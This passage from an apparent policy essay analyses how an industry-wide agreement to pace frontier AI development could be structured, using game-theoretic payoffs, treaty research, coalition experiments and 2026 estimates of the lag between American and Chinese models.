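A critic could fairly say that these companies are exaggerating the dilemma. OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic in the same quarter that OpenAI paused training. Anthropic told investors about a delay before it sold shares, and still raised $81 billion. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei's second essay announced the six-week delay, WPXI reported.

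The share price is weak evidence, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes this point and adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The post still accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI's success that quarter is not much better evidence, because its customers were mostly using models it had trained before the pause.

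The pauses also brought the companies private benefits that the six-developer game leaves out. Anthropic used part of its delay to secure its model weights against theft, which protects its own property as well as the public. OpenAI had good reason to avoid another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. A company has its own reason to stop and repair its systems when the repairs are worth the lost time. Pacing, however, could require it to hold back a model that already works well, mainly for other people's benefit.

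Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic survived and kept growing, but if Amodei is right, it lost much of the advantage that would have let it slow down again. His estimate is not independent, and nobody can say how much of the weak third quarter was due to the hold.

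A company may be able to withstand one delay but not a series of them. If each new model doubled the speed of research, every 90-day wait would set a developer back 45 days, about the length of Anthropic's current delay. A developer that waited alone twice in a year would lose a three-month lead.

Anthropic does not appear to think it could bear the delay alone. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators alone but wants any further pacing to apply to the whole industry. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, which the waiting period would slow. Its own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one it wants for everyone. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment, so he may lengthen it, but for now the difference roughly indicates how much less delay Anthropic will accept when its rivals don't have to wait.

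## How a minimum number of signatories changes the decision to sign

A minimum-participation clause would let Anthropic promise the longer wait without the risk of being the only developer to wait that long. The company could sign but keep to its own 14 days until, say, four other frontier developers had signed, then start waiting 90 days.

Almost all international environmental agreements set a minimum number of participants, according to Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article on treaty ratification, treats these rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. A government may be willing to cut emissions alongside its neighbours but unwilling to commit while it doubts that they will follow. The minimum removes that worry. It also changes what a signatory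 can gain by leaving, which is the subject of most of the theory.

### When an agreement holds together

No international institution can force countries to join an environmental agreement, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) points out, so an agreement lasts only if every country prefers to stick with its choice. AI developers are in much the same position until a government passes a statute.

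The usual test of whether an agreement will last comes from research on cartels. A company outside a price-fixing cartel can profit from the high prices that the members maintain, much as a non-signatory benefits from others' restraint. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, credit the test to 1983 work on cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues and to later work on environmental agreements by Barrett and others.

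Let S(k) be the payoff to each developer that slows when k developers slow, and let R(k) be the payoff to each that races. An agreement with k signatories is *internally stable* if no signatory gains by leaving:

S(k) ≥ R(k − 1)

It is *externally stable* if no non-signatory gains by joining:

R(k) ≥ S(k + 1)

The number changes by one in each formula because a developer that leaves or joins changes how many are slowing.

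In the six-developer game, S(k) is 3k − 7 and R(k) is 3k. Without a minimum-participation clause, no agreement is internally stable, because a developer always receives 4 more by racing than by signing. For example, one of three signatories would receive 2 by staying and 6 by leaving.

Suppose the agreement lapses whenever it has fewer than three signatories. If one of the three leaves, the other two also stop slowing, and the developer that left receives 0 instead of the 6 it would have received if they had continued. Each developer receives 2 by staying, so all three stay. Each is a pivotal signatory. A fourth developer would receive 5 by joining and 9 by staying out, so it stays out, and half of the developers continue to race.

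A minimum of two attracts nobody, because two developers that slow receive −1 each. Higher minimums do better for everyone, as long as the developers actually reach them:

| Minimum | Each signatory receives | A signatory that leaves receives | Each non-signatory receives | All six together receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 55 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | – | 66 |

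These results hold only if the clause applies throughout the life of the agreement. If it applied only on the day the agreement took effect, and the remaining signatories stayed bound after others left, a developer could help reach the minimum of three, leave the next day and collect its 6.

Another advantage of a minimum of six is that no developer can regret signing. If all five rivals sign, a developer receives 11 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any rival refuses, the developer's signature has no effect. With a minimum of three, a developer may regret signing if three rivals would have signed anyway, because it would have received 9 by staying out.

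### The price of requiring everyone

The drawback of a minimum of six is that it gives every developer a veto. A developer might use the veto because it thinks the terms are bad or because its board is nervous. It might also hold out for a concession, knowing the others cannot start without it.

Requiring every developer to sign makes an agreement much more likely to fail than a slightly lower minimum would, even when each developer is very likely to accept. Suppose each of six developers independently accepts with probability 0.9. The chance that all six accept is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The chance that exactly five accept is 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 35%, so an agreement with a minimum of five would succeed 89% of the time. With a minimum of four, it would succeed 98% of the time.

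But this calculation overstates the benefit of lower minimums, because it assumes that a developer is equally likely to accept under any minimum. If five signatures are enough, a developer has a reason to leave the signing to the other five. If one does, the other five must all accept, and the chance of an agreement falls from 89% to 59%. With the payoffs in the table, the six developers together would then receive an average of 32 under the minimum of five, compared with 35 under the minimum of six. If nobody holds out deliberately and refusals are random, the average under the minimum of five is 55.

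The right minimum therefore depends on why a developer might refuse. Requiring every developer to sign works well against free riding, but it works poorly when a chief executive simply dislikes the idea. Developers would also influence each other's decisions. A refusal by Google could give Meta an excuse to refuse, and four quick signatures could put pressure on the fifth developer. If so, unanimous agreement is more likely than the 53% that assumes independent decisions.

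### Who would choose a high minimum

Parties that hope to free-ride may still agree to a minimum number of signatories, even though it makes free-riding harder. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled this as a three-stage game in which countries set the minimum and decide whether to sign. They found that some of the countries form an agreement and that the minimum sustains it.

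The six-developer game shows why a developer might vote for a high minimum. Suppose the developers choose the minimum, m, before anyone knows who will sign, and each thinks it has an m in 6 chance of being a signatory. Its expected payoff is

(m/6) × (3m − 7) + ((6 − m)/6) × 3m = 11m/6

Each developer's expected payoff rises from 5.5 at a minimum of three signatories to 11 at a minimum of six, so every developer votes for six. Even a developer certain that it could stay out would vote for five, because its payoff rises from 9 to 15 when five others restrain themselves instead of three. The developers' interests conflict only later, when somebody has to sign.

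Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) studied a minimum for an agreement on greenhouse gases. They found that the best minimum changes little with circumstances, and that an agreement may have better prospects when many countries could join. One likely reason is that reaching the minimum then depends less on any particular country. If each country independently accepts with probability 0.9, getting at least five acceptances out of ten is almost certain, whereas getting five out of five happens only 59% of the time. There are only about five American frontier developers, so they are easy to convene but hard to replace if one refuses.

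Developers also differ. Weikard and colleagues allowed for unequal countries and found that requiring all of them to sign would still be efficient, but a country or developer may refuse to sign even under an efficient rule. Suppose that slowing directly costs one of the six developers 13 instead of 1, perhaps because it has just paid for an enormous data center. Under a minimum of six, it would receive −1 instead of 11, so it would refuse to sign, which would block the agreement. The other five could lower the minimum to five and receive 8 each, while the sixth received 15. The prospect of receiving 15 also gives a developer with ordinary costs a reason to claim that its costs are large.

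A party's size may influence the minimum it asks for. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) reports a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, in which small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high minimums. A small party has more to fear from large ones staying out, and a high minimum gives it a veto it would otherwise lack. By the same logic, xAI might insist on unanimity more firmly than OpenAI would, although nobody has surveyed the developers.

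A minimum can also be combined with a rule that compels the remaining developers to join. Harstad's *Flexible Integration* examines how the members of the European Union should decide who takes part in a common policy. The best rule it considers uses two thresholds, one for minimum participation and one for mandatory participation. For AI, a government could let an agreement start once four developers had signed and promise to seek a law binding the rest once five had. Harstad found that letting willing members go ahead alone works better when members differ greatly and affect each other little. AI developers differ greatly but also affect each other greatly, so his result does not settle which approach suits them.

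Whatever minimum the parties choose, reaching it is weak evidence of how much they have achieved. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* describes a 2013 model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large agreements are stable only if they include countries that suffer relatively little from pollution and contribute little to reducing it. A pacing agreement could likewise reach a minimum of ten by signing up companies that would not have trained a frontier model anyway.

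### What happened when people played the game

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let people choose a minimum number of members for a coalition and then decide whether to join it. They divided 72 participants into groups of six, which stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could pay 10 to make a contribution worth 4.5 to everyone in the group, including the player. A player who contributed alone lost 5.5, but if all six contributed, each gained 17. Contributors came out ahead if there were at least three of them, since each then received at least 13.5 for the 10 they paid.

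The players first spent a minute voting on the minimum. They could see one another's votes and change their own, and the most popular number won. They then had another minute to join or decline, with a running count of what the others had done, so each player knew whether the agreement depended on them. Every member paid if the number who joined reached the minimum, and otherwise nobody paid.

In half of the groups, every contribution was useful, so the group earned most when all six members contributed. In the others, contributions after the third were worth nothing, so the group earned most when three members contributed and three free-rode. In some groups, players also benefited unequally, but this did not significantly affect whether agreements formed.

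| Result | Best for all six to join | Best for only three to join |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose the best minimum | 86 of 120 rounds | 59 of 120 rounds |
| Agreement formed after that choice | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Agreement of any size formed | 102 of 120 rounds | 57 of 120 rounds |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The difference is larger than the last row shows. A group that never cooperated would have earned 37% of the maximum in the first setting and 54% in the second. Above those baselines, the groups achieved about 80% of the possible gain when everyone was needed and about 32% when three were enough.

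The failures in the second setting were mostly deliberate. Players chose a minimum of three and then failed to reach it 31 times, and in 18 of those cases somebody who had voted for that minimum blocked the agreement. In the groups with equal benefits, a player who blocked a three-person agreement gave up a profit of 3.5 and stopped each of the free riders from gaining 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues explain this by an aversion to inequality, where a player is glad if others form the agreement but would rather have nothing than pay while three people ride free. These groups also chose a minimum of six in 31 rounds, although half of the contributions would be wasted, and reached it in 22.

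The comparison with agreements that had no minimum is weaker because it relies on separate experiments that also differed in other ways. McEvoy and colleagues cite three experiments with similar incentives but no minimum, in which groups earned between 22% and 60.5% of the maximum. Their own groups did better when everyone was needed. The published version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), keeps the main finding that the minimum works very well when everyone has to take part, but that players often block profitable agreements that allow free riding.

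This result is encouraging for a pacing agreement if the frontier slows only when every frontier developer holds back, but discouraging if three would be enough, because the three might refuse out of resentment. Executives answer to shareholders and may be less willing than students to give up money for fairness, though some have been feuding for years and may also act on resentment. The players also knew exactly what each outcome was worth, whereas developers disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would cost them.

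### The contest to be left out

When an agreement needs only some of the players, each player does best if others form it without them. In *Not It*, McEvoy tested how hard people try to stay out, using nearly the same payoffs as the six-developer game. Each contributor paid 7 and gave everyone 3, but there were ten players, and each also received a fixed 8. An agreement needed three members. In theory, the first seven players to decide should all refuse, leaving the last three to choose between joining and getting no benefit from an agreement.

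Participants were more generous than the theory predicts, at least when generosity required little sacrifice. Agreements formed in 96% of the 52 rounds, and most of the early decisions were to join. The agreements averaged 4.3 members, and 70% had more members than they needed.

McEvoy then raised the cost of contributing from 7 to about 15, so that an agreement needed six members. In each of the first four positions in the decision order, at least half of the players refused to join. Agreements formed in 62% of rounds, and 88% of those had exactly six members. The higher cost both increased the number of members needed and made free riding more attractive, and the experiment cannot separate these two likely causes. Slowing down is expensive for a frontier developer, so the higher-cost version is probably the better guide. If so, a public refusal from Meta could be an attempt to get the others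 to form the agreement without it, even if Meta would join rather than see the agreement fail.

### Asking for less to attract more

Negotiators who cannot reach the minimum number of signatories may be tempted to weaken the terms until enough parties sign. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested whether this works. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten for ten paid rounds, in which each student chose how much to contribute to a common good. A selfish student would have contributed 5 tokens, but the group would have earned the most if everyone had contributed 50.

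In some groups, students could join an agreement that required its members to contribute whatever was best for the members as a whole. In others, it required only a share, α, of that amount. In theory, the largest stable agreement has

(2 + √(3 − 2α)) / α

members, rounded down. That gives three members when the agreement asks for the full amount (α = 1) and six when it asks for half.

In the laboratory, the full terms attracted 3.5 members on average and the half terms attracted 3.2. Weakening the terms did not attract more members, and the average contribution across all ten students fell from 12.1 to 8.5. Students with no agreement contributed 12.3.

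Dannenberg and colleagues had more success when members set the terms themselves. After seeing how many had joined, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and all members had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed. This rule set a minimum for contributions, not for the number of members. On average, 5.1 students joined, and the average contribution rose to 14.8. When all ten students had to take part in setting the minimum, the average contribution reached 22.1, the best result in the experiment but still less than half of the ideal.

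For an agreement on pace, this suggests that cutting a 90-day wait to 45 days would not necessarily bring in another developer. Letting the signatories set the length of the wait once they know who else has signed might do more to attract developers. The risk is that the most reluctant signatory would then decide how long everybody waits. In the experiment, the larger the agreement, the further its terms tended to fall below what would have been best for its members.

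### When signatories would rather carry on

A minimum-participation clause deters a signatory from leaving only if that signatory believes the others would then stop slowing development. With a minimum of three, the signatory should believe this, because the remaining two would each receive −1 if they kept slowing. McEvoy's model assumes that members stop slowing once it no longer benefits them, so an agreement among three would hold even without a written clause.

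A minimum of six is less credible. If one developer leaves, the other five would each receive 0 by letting the agreement lapse and 8 by ignoring the clause and continuing. They would probably continue, and the developer that left would receive 15 instead of 11, so a developer that expects this will leave.

A developer considering leaving might reconsider if it expects others to follow. Suppose more developers leave until only three are still slowing, at which point another departure would end the slowdown. The first to leave would then receive 9, less than the 11 it received under the agreement requiring everyone. Under a minimum of five, the same sequence would raise its payoff from 8 to 9, so it would still leave. Requiring everyone can therefore be more durable than requiring nearly everyone, though this result depends on the payoffs chosen for the game.

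A government broker can make it more believable that the agreement will lapse if participation falls below the minimum. If the companies need the government's legal permission to coordinate, that permission could expire automatically at that point, making it legally risky for them to continue. But the government also represents the public, which is safer if five developers slow down than if none do. Every signatory would know that a president who had just lost one of six would be under heavy pressure to keep the other five together.

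Deposits avoid this problem because they penalize the developer that leaves while letting the agreement continue. Dannenberg and colleagues mention a scheme in which players pay a deposit and get it back after keeping their promises. In the six-developer game, a developer gains 4 by leaving an agreement that continues, so a deposit of more than 4 would keep every signatory in. A real deposit would have to be very large to matter to companies with billions in revenue, and someone would have to rule on whether a signatory had forfeited it.

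### Getting the first signature

In the game, a developer that makes a conditional promise gives up nothing until the minimum is reached, so signing first should be easy. But a developer also loses nothing by refusing when too few others are going to sign. If two developers refuse under a minimum of six, the other four lose nothing by refusing as well, and an agreement that all six would welcome never starts.

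Signing first may also carry risks that the game leaves out. Investors could take the signature as a sign that the company expects to slow down, and customers might start looking at its rivals. A broker can reduce these risks by collecting all the signatures on the same day, as happened with the White House accord. It could also keep signatures confidential until enough companies have signed, but then early signatures would not encourage others to join. In the costly version of McEvoy's experiment, players were more likely to join when more people already had.

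### Paying developers to take part

A broker might also offer something developers want. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary "matchmaker" that would help pairs of developers share computing power, data and research. Such deals speed up AI development, so the matchmaker would charge a *Pigouvian* fee, equal to the expected harm a deal causes to everyone else, and spend the money on alignment research.

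A developer would use this service if the fee were lower than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging it alone. Once two developers had met, they might make their next deal privately to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught doing this from future deals. Suppose a developer gains 10 from each deal, before paying 1 as its half of the fee. It expects one deal a year and values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's. Evading the fee once would save it 1, but if it were excluded it would lose future deals worth 81. This assumes that exclusion leaves the developer with no partners. If its old partners kept dealing with it privately, it would lose far less.

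Exclusion is a weak threat while the matchmaker has few members, so this scheme also needs a critical mass. Kapelko argues that the scheme can do some good before reaching it, because even the first deal pays for some safety research. An agreement to slow down is harder to start, because a developer that slows down alone receives a payoff of −4. Kapelko's argument fails, though, if too much of the research funded by the fees also makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that beyond a certain share, adding more deals cannot make up for this.

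Kapelko criticises earlier models of AI races, including those by Han and colleagues, for relying on a regulator without explaining who would pay for it or give it authority. The fee would fund the regulator, but it is much less clear that anyone could set it correctly, because there is no agreed estimate of the damage AI might do, a problem Kapelko compares to pricing carbon emissions. The proposal is purely theoretical and includes no minimum-participation clause. Its deals would also bring powerful AI sooner in the hope that safety research catches up, which is nearly the opposite of pacing.

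A government brokering a pacing agreement could borrow the threat of exclusion by reserving valuable data sets or contracts for signatories. In the six-developer game, a benefit worth more than 4 to each signatory would make slowing the better choice whatever the others did, so the agreement would not need a minimum number of signatories. Smaller benefits would still make staying outside less attractive.

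A simpler way to stop developers from holding out in the hope that others will sign is to name the required developers in the clause instead of giving a number. If the agreement takes effect only when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, no other developer can take the place of any of the three. This also gives each of them a veto, so a broker should name only developers whose absence would let frontier AI advance as fast as before.

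## Which developers must sign for the pace to change

A broker can estimate whose absence would matter by comparing the agreed delay with the lag of the most advanced non-signatory. The frontier slips by whichever is smaller:

delay to the frontier = min(agreed delay, lag of the most advanced non-signatory)

Suppose the leading developer would have reached a given level of capability on 1 January, but an agreement delays it by six months, to 1 July. A non-signatory three months behind continues at its usual pace and reaches that level on 1 April. The agreement has delayed the frontier by only three months, and the non-signatory now leads.

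The rule assumes that lags stay constant and that non-signatories make no extra effort to catch up. The agreed delay here means the time signatories actually lose, which is shorter than a waiting period if they continue other research during it.

### Six developers with different lags

Suppose six developers have lags of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 months, and the agreed delay is six months.

| Who stays out | Number that sign | The frontier slips by | Who leads afterwards |
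|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 months | The original leader |
| The developer 9 months behind | 5 | 6 months | The original leader |
| The developers 3, 5 and 9 months behind | 3 | 3 months | The developer that was 3 months behind |
| The developer 1 month behind | 5 | 1 month | The developer that was 1 month behind |
| The leader | 5 | 0 months | The original leader, now 7 months ahead |

Five developers sign in three of these cases, but the frontier is delayed by six months in one, by one month in another and not at all in the third. The earlier game could not show this difference because its developers were identical, so it didn't matter which of them signed.

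A delay takes full effect only if every developer whose lag is shorter than the delay signs. A six-month delay needs five of these developers, a three-month delay needs three, and a one-month delay needs only the leader. If only the top three are willing to sign, they gain nothing by agreeing to six months instead of three. The frontier is delayed by three months either way, but with the longer delay the original leader ends up three months behind a non-signatory instead of level with it.

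Under the rule's assumptions, a partial agreement can delay AI by only a fixed amount of time, because each wait reduces the signatories' lead over non-signatories. If signatories lost three months a year to Amodei's 90-day waits, a non-signatory that started seven months behind would catch up after about 28 months, and the waits would then no longer slow the frontier.

### Four ways to write the threshold

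A count, such as "any five frontier developers", is the easiest threshold to check, but it doesn't specify which developers must sign. Organisers can reach it by recruiting companies that were never going to lead, and a corporate group might try to sign once for each of its AI divisions. A count also goes out of date. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. Five signatures would have covered most of that field, but they cover less of it each time a new company catches up. If two signatories merge, the count falls even though all the signatories are still slowing down.

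Naming the companies that must sign prevents weak developers from counting in place of strong ones. A named company could still move its most advanced training to a partner that is not on the list, so the clause would have to cover partners and subsidiaries. Lists also go out of date quickly. One based on the White House signatories of July 2023 would omit xAI and give a veto to Inflection, which no longer trains frontier models. One that named DeepSeek as the only important Chinese developer would have missed Z.ai. By July 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best at hacking among *open-weight* models (those whose weights anyone can download), according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

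The drafters could instead require signatories to hold a certain share of the industry's computing power or revenue. But a developer's size is a poor guide to how advanced it is. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). If those labs were the whole industry, the Americans would hold 94% of its computing power, so an agreement that required 90% could take effect without any Chinese lab signing it.

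Compute is a poor guide to the capabilities of individual models too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 in January 2026 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with over seven times as much compute as GPT-5. Epoch calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for compute to predict these scores.

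Revenue is also a flawed measure because prices differ enormously. AISI spent about $85 on one long hacking test with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but estimates a cost of $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at DeepSeek's own prices. A developer with low prices could therefore have many users but a tiny share of revenue. Both kinds of share adjust automatically as companies grow, shrink or merge, but companies can influence the figures, for example by renting chips through a partner or counting AI income as search income.

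A lag rule would require every developer within, say, six months of the leader to sign. The size of that lag determines how far the frontier slips. The rule would also give a definite meaning to phrases such as "all relevant organizations", which Anterola and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind's safety framework. A developer could try to avoid signing by holding back its best model or making it do badly on the tests, so an examiner would need access to unreleased models.

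A lag rule, which requires every developer within six months of the leader to sign, keeps up with changes in the industry but can make the agreement fragile. A start-up that came that close and refused to sign could suspend everyone else's obligations. The best compromise is probably a named list of required signatories that an independent body updates every six months, based on how far each developer lags the leader. A developer added to the list would have until the next update to sign, and the agreement would stay in force in the meantime.

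### How far apart the developers are

Amodei's estimate that American developers are a few months apart roughly matches Epoch AI's scores from the spring of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the other three were about two to four months behind OpenAI.

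If these gaps were exact, a refusal by Meta would have limited any joint delay to less than four months, a refusal by Google to a little over two, and a refusal by OpenAI would have prevented it altogether. But the gaps are far from exact. Epoch's range for Muse Spark's score is 151.5 to 163.7, a difference equivalent to more than ten months of progress. Some of this uncertainty affects all the models' scores in the same way, so the gaps between them are more reliable than the scores themselves. The order could still be wrong, particularly because Anthropic was holding back Mythos at the time.

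Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so estimates for open-weight models also roughly indicate how far behind Chinese developers are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, which is for hacking and dates from October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates a shorter lag, using a different index of general ability, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

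| Estimate | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, reported by Mathur | November 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 or 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3.4 months |
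| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as catching up. For each day from January to May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. It allowed for chance by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, which gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

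The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared, because the best scores rise in jumps as developers release new models. Suppose the best American score rose from 149 in June to 152 in September, and a Chinese model scored 150 in December. The lag is six months if the Chinese model is matched to the June model, and three if it is matched to the September model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and measure the distance between them.

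Reports that China has almost caught up often measure the gap in scores instead of time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scored only about 4% higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out the same week, but at the recent rate of progress a gap of that size represents nearly six months.

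The lag also depends on the skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. For an agreement meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the relevant lag is in coding and AI research. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones on long coding tasks, so a general index may overstate how much time such an agreement could gain.

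Most of these figures probably understate the lead of American developers. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased for months, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to the Chinese lag to account for this.

The estimates also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. In hacking, AISI found that it had narrowed by July 2026 from the six to ten months measured through most of 2025. Epoch's average for general ability rose from three months in its earlier study to four.

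If only American developers agreed to a six-month delay, frontier AI progress would be delayed by four months if Chinese developers were four months behind, and by the full six if they were seven months behind. A three-month delay would have its full effect in either case, provided that the lag did not change once the agreement began.

### Customers, staff and investors

A non-signatory that won customers from the signatories could use the revenue to catch up faster. If a developer three months behind closed one month of the gap this way, the agreement would delay the frontier by two months instead of three.

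Customers of a developer that slows down already have alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. But a competitor that gains those customers would need many months to buy chips with the new revenue and train a model on them. Lost customers are therefore a bigger threat to an agreement that lasts for years than to a single three-month delay. ChinaTalk also doubts that the revenue American labs lost by slowing would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

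Investors can act faster, because a non-signatory about to take the lead could raise money on that prospect before it won any customers. Researchers who change jobs bring their knowledge of methods with them, so even a few could shorten their new employer's lag.

A delay can change which developer leads, as may have happened early in Anthropic's history. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said this had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. Anthropic had hoped to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI started one anyway. No one can know whether an earlier Claude would have had ChatGPT's success, and Amodei has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice.

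### What non-signatories learn from signatories

A non-signatory that learns from the leaders will also slow down when they do. It can learn through *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. It can also use methods that the leaders have already shown to work, or buy the same training data later at a lower price. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider.

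The Institute for Progress estimates that America's compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs close about half of that gap through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese models are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. These estimates rest on little direct evidence, partly because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they distil.

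Suppose a share f of the signatories' delay passes on to the non-signatory. The rule becomes

delay to the frontier = min(agreed delay, lag + f × agreed delay)

If the signatories agree to a six-month delay and a non-signatory is three months behind them, the frontier slips by three months, provided the non-signatory learns nothing from the signatories. If half of the delay carries over to the non-signatory, it also loses three months, and the frontier slips by the full six. If half carries over but the non-signatory is only one month behind, the frontier slips by four months.

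The value of f depends on what the agreement restricts. A delay in training or release leaves followers with fewer new models to copy. If a waiting period applies only to a company's own research and the company sells the model in the meantime, followers have just as many models to copy, and rivals could train on the model's answers while the company's own researchers were not allowed to use it. One American developer outside the agreement could also undo much of its effect, because Chinese companies could learn from that developer's models instead.

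American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If this lasts, Chinese developers will fall further behind even without an agreement, but a slowdown will hold them back less, because they will depend less on new American models. It may not last, because the protections hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the steps it takes, which are useful for training a rival.

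### Chips and cloud computing in place of a signature

A supplier of compute can put a developer that refuses to sign further behind. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. If 16 times as much compute gives a 13-month lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, each halving of a developer's compute should add about three months to its lag. Halving the compute of a non-signatory that is one month behind could raise the possible delay from one month to about four.

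This arithmetic is crude, and a chip supplier could not achieve the effect quickly, because if Nvidia stopped selling to a non-signatory, the chips already in the developer's data centers would keep working. Google also designs its own chips, so Nvidia has less power over it than over most other developers. A cloud provider can act faster by ending a rental contract, but only against developers that rent much of their compute. Suppliers would also lose sales, so the government might have to order such restrictions. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to help restrain China without relying on its agreement.

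The same relation between compute and time suggests that signatories could give up a lot of compute without falling far behind. If American developers halved theirs, they would lose roughly three months of their lead over China. This is partly why ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably stay ahead, though with a smaller lead.

### When a partial agreement slows the frontier

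A partial agreement slows the frontier if the leader signs and every developer that stays out is well behind. Based on the estimates from 2026, the five American frontier developers could probably delay the frontier by three months without any Chinese company signing. Whether they could delay it by six months depends on which estimate is right and on how much Chinese developers would lose by having fewer models to copy. Amodei writes in his first essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The companies could keep their positions relative to one another if all five took part. The American lead would shrink, but it would survive as long as the total delay stayed shorter than the Chinese lag.

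When a close rival stays out, the agreement mostly changes who leads. If Google were two months behind and refused to join a six-month delay, the frontier would slip by two months, and Google would be four months ahead when the delay ended. The public would gain a little time, but the companies that had been willing to wait would have less influence over later development. Google might use its lead to take more care, but the agreement would not require it to.

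An agreement will not slow frontier AI development unless the leading developer signs. A slowdown agreed by Mistral, Cohere and Samsung would not delay it, however strict the terms, because they are too far behind. A broker cannot be sure which developer leads while companies keep their best models unreleased, so it would need signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for any delay, and from Meta and xAI as well for a delay of more than a few months.

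## What happened in other industries when some firms stayed out

Brokers in other industries have also had to decide whose participation they needed and what to do about those who refused. The brokers who dealt with American gun makers, cigarette companies, Mexico's creditors and the countries that used ozone-destroying chemicals treated outsiders in very different ways.

### Guns: one manufacturer signs

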